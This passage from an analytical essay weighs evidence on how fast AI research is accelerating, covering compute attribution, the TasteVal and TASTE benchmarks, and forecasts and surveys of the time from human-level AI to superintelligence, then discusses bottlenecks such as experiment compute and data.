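In that second case, AI's help with research accounts for 55% of the joint gain and the extra chips for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credited to AI, which gives 44% for AI's help and 36% for research chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that doesn't include chips used for experiments.

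The next table applies both views to a doubling of progress. It sets the earlier pace to 1 and again assumes that larger training runs accounted for a third of it.

| Source of progress | Earlier pace | Current pace, METR's guess | Current pace, Tadepalli's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Research at its earlier speed | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| AI's help with research | – | 0.80 | 0.44 |
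| More chips for experiments | – | – | 0.36 |
| Other causes | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for 40% of current progress. Under Tadepalli's split, it accounts for 22%, while larger training runs and extra experiments account for about 35%. Money also paid for the staff and chips behind the earlier research, so its full contribution is larger than either breakdown shows.

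Tadepalli's split assumes that each additional research chip costs the same as the last. That is probably wrong, since Anthropic has to buy chips in a tight market or divert them from training and paying customers. If extra chips become more expensive, the company adds fewer of them, and AI accounts for more of the joint gain. But the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute for AI's part of that gain to reach 80%. Even then, AI's help would explain only 64% of the total acceleration, because METR attributes a fifth of it to causes other than AI, and so also other than the chips that AI made worth buying.

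The two views also concern slightly different questions. If Anthropic added research chips only because AI had made its researchers so productive, then AI caused the whole 80%, but nearly half of its effect came through spending on chips. That would be a fast form of investment feedback, because a company can reassign chips it already has. It would stop when the company ran out of both chips to reassign and money to rent more.

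The money loop seems to have strengthened at about the same time as the research loop. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at an annual rate of about 6.5-fold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, so growth may already have peaked.

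Outsiders could choose between these explanations if they knew how many chips Anthropic had moved into research since October 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their computing power and how much of their research is done by AI. Publishing these figures regularly would show whether research sped up most when AI improved or when researchers got more chips.

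### Better experiments on the same chip

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from the results when given a problem and a fixed amount of computing power. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and adapting existing models. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours, spread over at most five days.

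Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt at each task served as the standard.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert, so a result that took the expert 40 hours of chip time would take the model about 17. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead may be small. Each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

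Choosing experiments twice as well halves the time needed to reach the same finding. Money can't easily buy this gain, because extra chips don't shorten the wait for each experiment's result.

The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. At the new rate, it would grow 16-fold in a year. However, Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they looked only at the models' final scores and ignored how soon the models reached them. Relative to the experts' scores, these final scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

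The models have recently become much quicker at matching what experts can do, but the rate at which their best results improve hasn't changed. The second trend may matter more for the time from human-level to superhuman AI, because a superintelligent researcher has to find things that human experts wouldn't have found, as well as reach the same findings sooner.

A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code for every participant, human or machine. This stops a model from scoring well merely because it is a good programmer, but it leaves several things untested:

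- **Programming.** A model that plans good experiments may still introduce errors when it has to carry them out. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, although experienced people can complete them in hours or days.
- **Teamwork between the two skills.** A better coding agent might help the strongest planners most, or it might reduce their lead by rescuing badly described experiments.
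- **Research on many chips.** A leading developer runs large numbers of experiments at once and has to decide how to divide its chips among them.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no evidence that splitting the work made the models do worse than a single agent would have, but they warn that a different coding agent could change both the 2.3 and the doubling time. They also chose the research problems themselves, favoring ones with results that would be quick and easy to check, so the study doesn't test whether models can decide which problem is worth a year's work.

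### How long forecasters expect the interval to last

Davidson estimated in 2023 that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year, mainly because of faster software research. This is the only forecast here that starts and ends at those two points, in roughly the senses used so far.

The AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, starts its takeoff earlier, when AI can do all coding, and reaches superintelligence over the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that if this continued, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to 75%, which would stretch a one-year takeoff to 16 months.

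The forecast accounts for investment through an assumption about how fast computing power will grow. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and human research staff to slow, rather than surge with new investment when AI reaches human level. This slowdown would delay progress unless automation made up for it.

METR's assessment led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecast dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

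Human-level AI, as defined here, falls between these two milestones. An AI might be a superb AI researcher but a poor lawyer, while AI that beats top experts at everything is already better than an ordinary professional. If both milestones arrive in 2027, less than a year separates them, and the time from human-level AI to the second milestone would be even shorter. Some of the interval to superhuman AI would still remain after that, because the second milestone doesn't require AI to be far better than the experts.

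The forecast depends heavily on how much of the current speed-up comes from AI. Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is equivalent to attributing about 80% of the measured increase to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of this at under 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. In the runs of their model that match the 1.7 figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. If AI's share of the increase is instead Tadepalli's 44%, its direct contribution would be only about 1.4, and the rest of the speed-up would last only as long as Anthropic kept adding research chips.

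Their simpler methods give later dates, from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extends the trend in Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up, so it has the same weakness as the staff surveys.

None of these methods seems to account for better AI attracting more money. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added AI companies' revenue as evidence of how close AI was to automating coding. The method treats revenue as a sign of AI's ability and doesn't model companies spending it on chips.

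Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into the AI Futures Project's model. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that better choice of experiments alone could sustain runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive substitution. It assumes that the three-month doubling time continues and that eight small tasks represent research at leading companies.

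Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of AI taking over AI research completely, if the returns to research stay between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slows progress. The calculation covers only software, so it ignores any new investment.

Surveys of researchers give much longer intervals. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts in 2012 and 2013 to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75% chance within 30 years. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* started from the point when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate was a 10% chance that machines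 would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years, and a 60% chance within 30.

| Forecast | Start | End | Length | Treatment of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Less than a year | Assumed, with software research as the main cause |
| AI 2027 | AI can do all coding | Superintelligence | About a year, or 16–18 months at the observed pace | Growth in computing power assumed |
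| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Less than a year if both arrive in 2027 | No investment response |
| Chan and colleagues | AI research fully automated | Progress ten times as fast | About 1.5 years | Ignored |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | AI can do most professions | AI far surpasses everyone in most professions | 10% chance within 2 years, 75% within 30 | Left to respondents |
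| AI Impacts' 2022 survey | AI better and cheaper at every task | AI vastly better at all professions | 10% chance within 2 years, 60% within 30 | Left to respondents |

The surveys are hard to dismiss because the respondents included many people who didn't specialise in forecasting an intelligence explosion. But they answered before ChatGPT existed, and few of them are likely to have worked out how fast an automated laboratory might improve its own software. The shorter forecasts do account for this, but they depend on assumptions that nobody has tested beyond human level. A forecaster who doesn't fully trust either kind of evidence should allow for anything from months to decades.

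### Experiments, data and work that is hard to check

Sceptics of a short interval can doubt that AI researchers would have enough to work with, even if human-level AI provided millions of them. Chan and colleagues describe several of the obstacles, though they think an intelligence explosion is possible.

One possible limit is computing power for experiments. Methods that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that AI can't set off an intelligence explosion through software alone. But researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. TasteVal's results also suggest that AI can learn more from the same experiments. The evidence doesn't settle how much progress depends on large experiments.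 The more it does, the more an extra data centre would shorten the interval.

A large training run can last three months or more, so a company could complete at most about four a year if each had to build on the last. It could partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Nobody knows how much either approach can help.

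Data may run short too. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by letting models make their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This approach also suits AI research, where results are often quick to check.

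Other work, such as judging research proposals, is harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Estimated agreement among the researchers was 77%, even after they had discussed their disagreements. This is a small test on one subject, but it suggests that the efficiency measured by TasteVal doesn't fully carry over to judgements that nobody can check quickly.

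AI that judges proposals much worse than professionals do isn't yet at human level, so some of this weakness would delay human-level AI without lengthening the interval that follows. Once AI reaches human level, the difficulty is getting far beyond it. If experts agree only 77% of the time, their preferences are a noisy guide even to human judgement, and a model can't learn from them which of its ideas are better than anything the experts would recognise.

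The outcome of the research would eventually show who was right. This may take hours or weeks in AI research, but in biology it can depend on experiments that are slow, expensive and hard to interpret. More investment could pay for more of these experiments at once, but a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years would still take at least two years.
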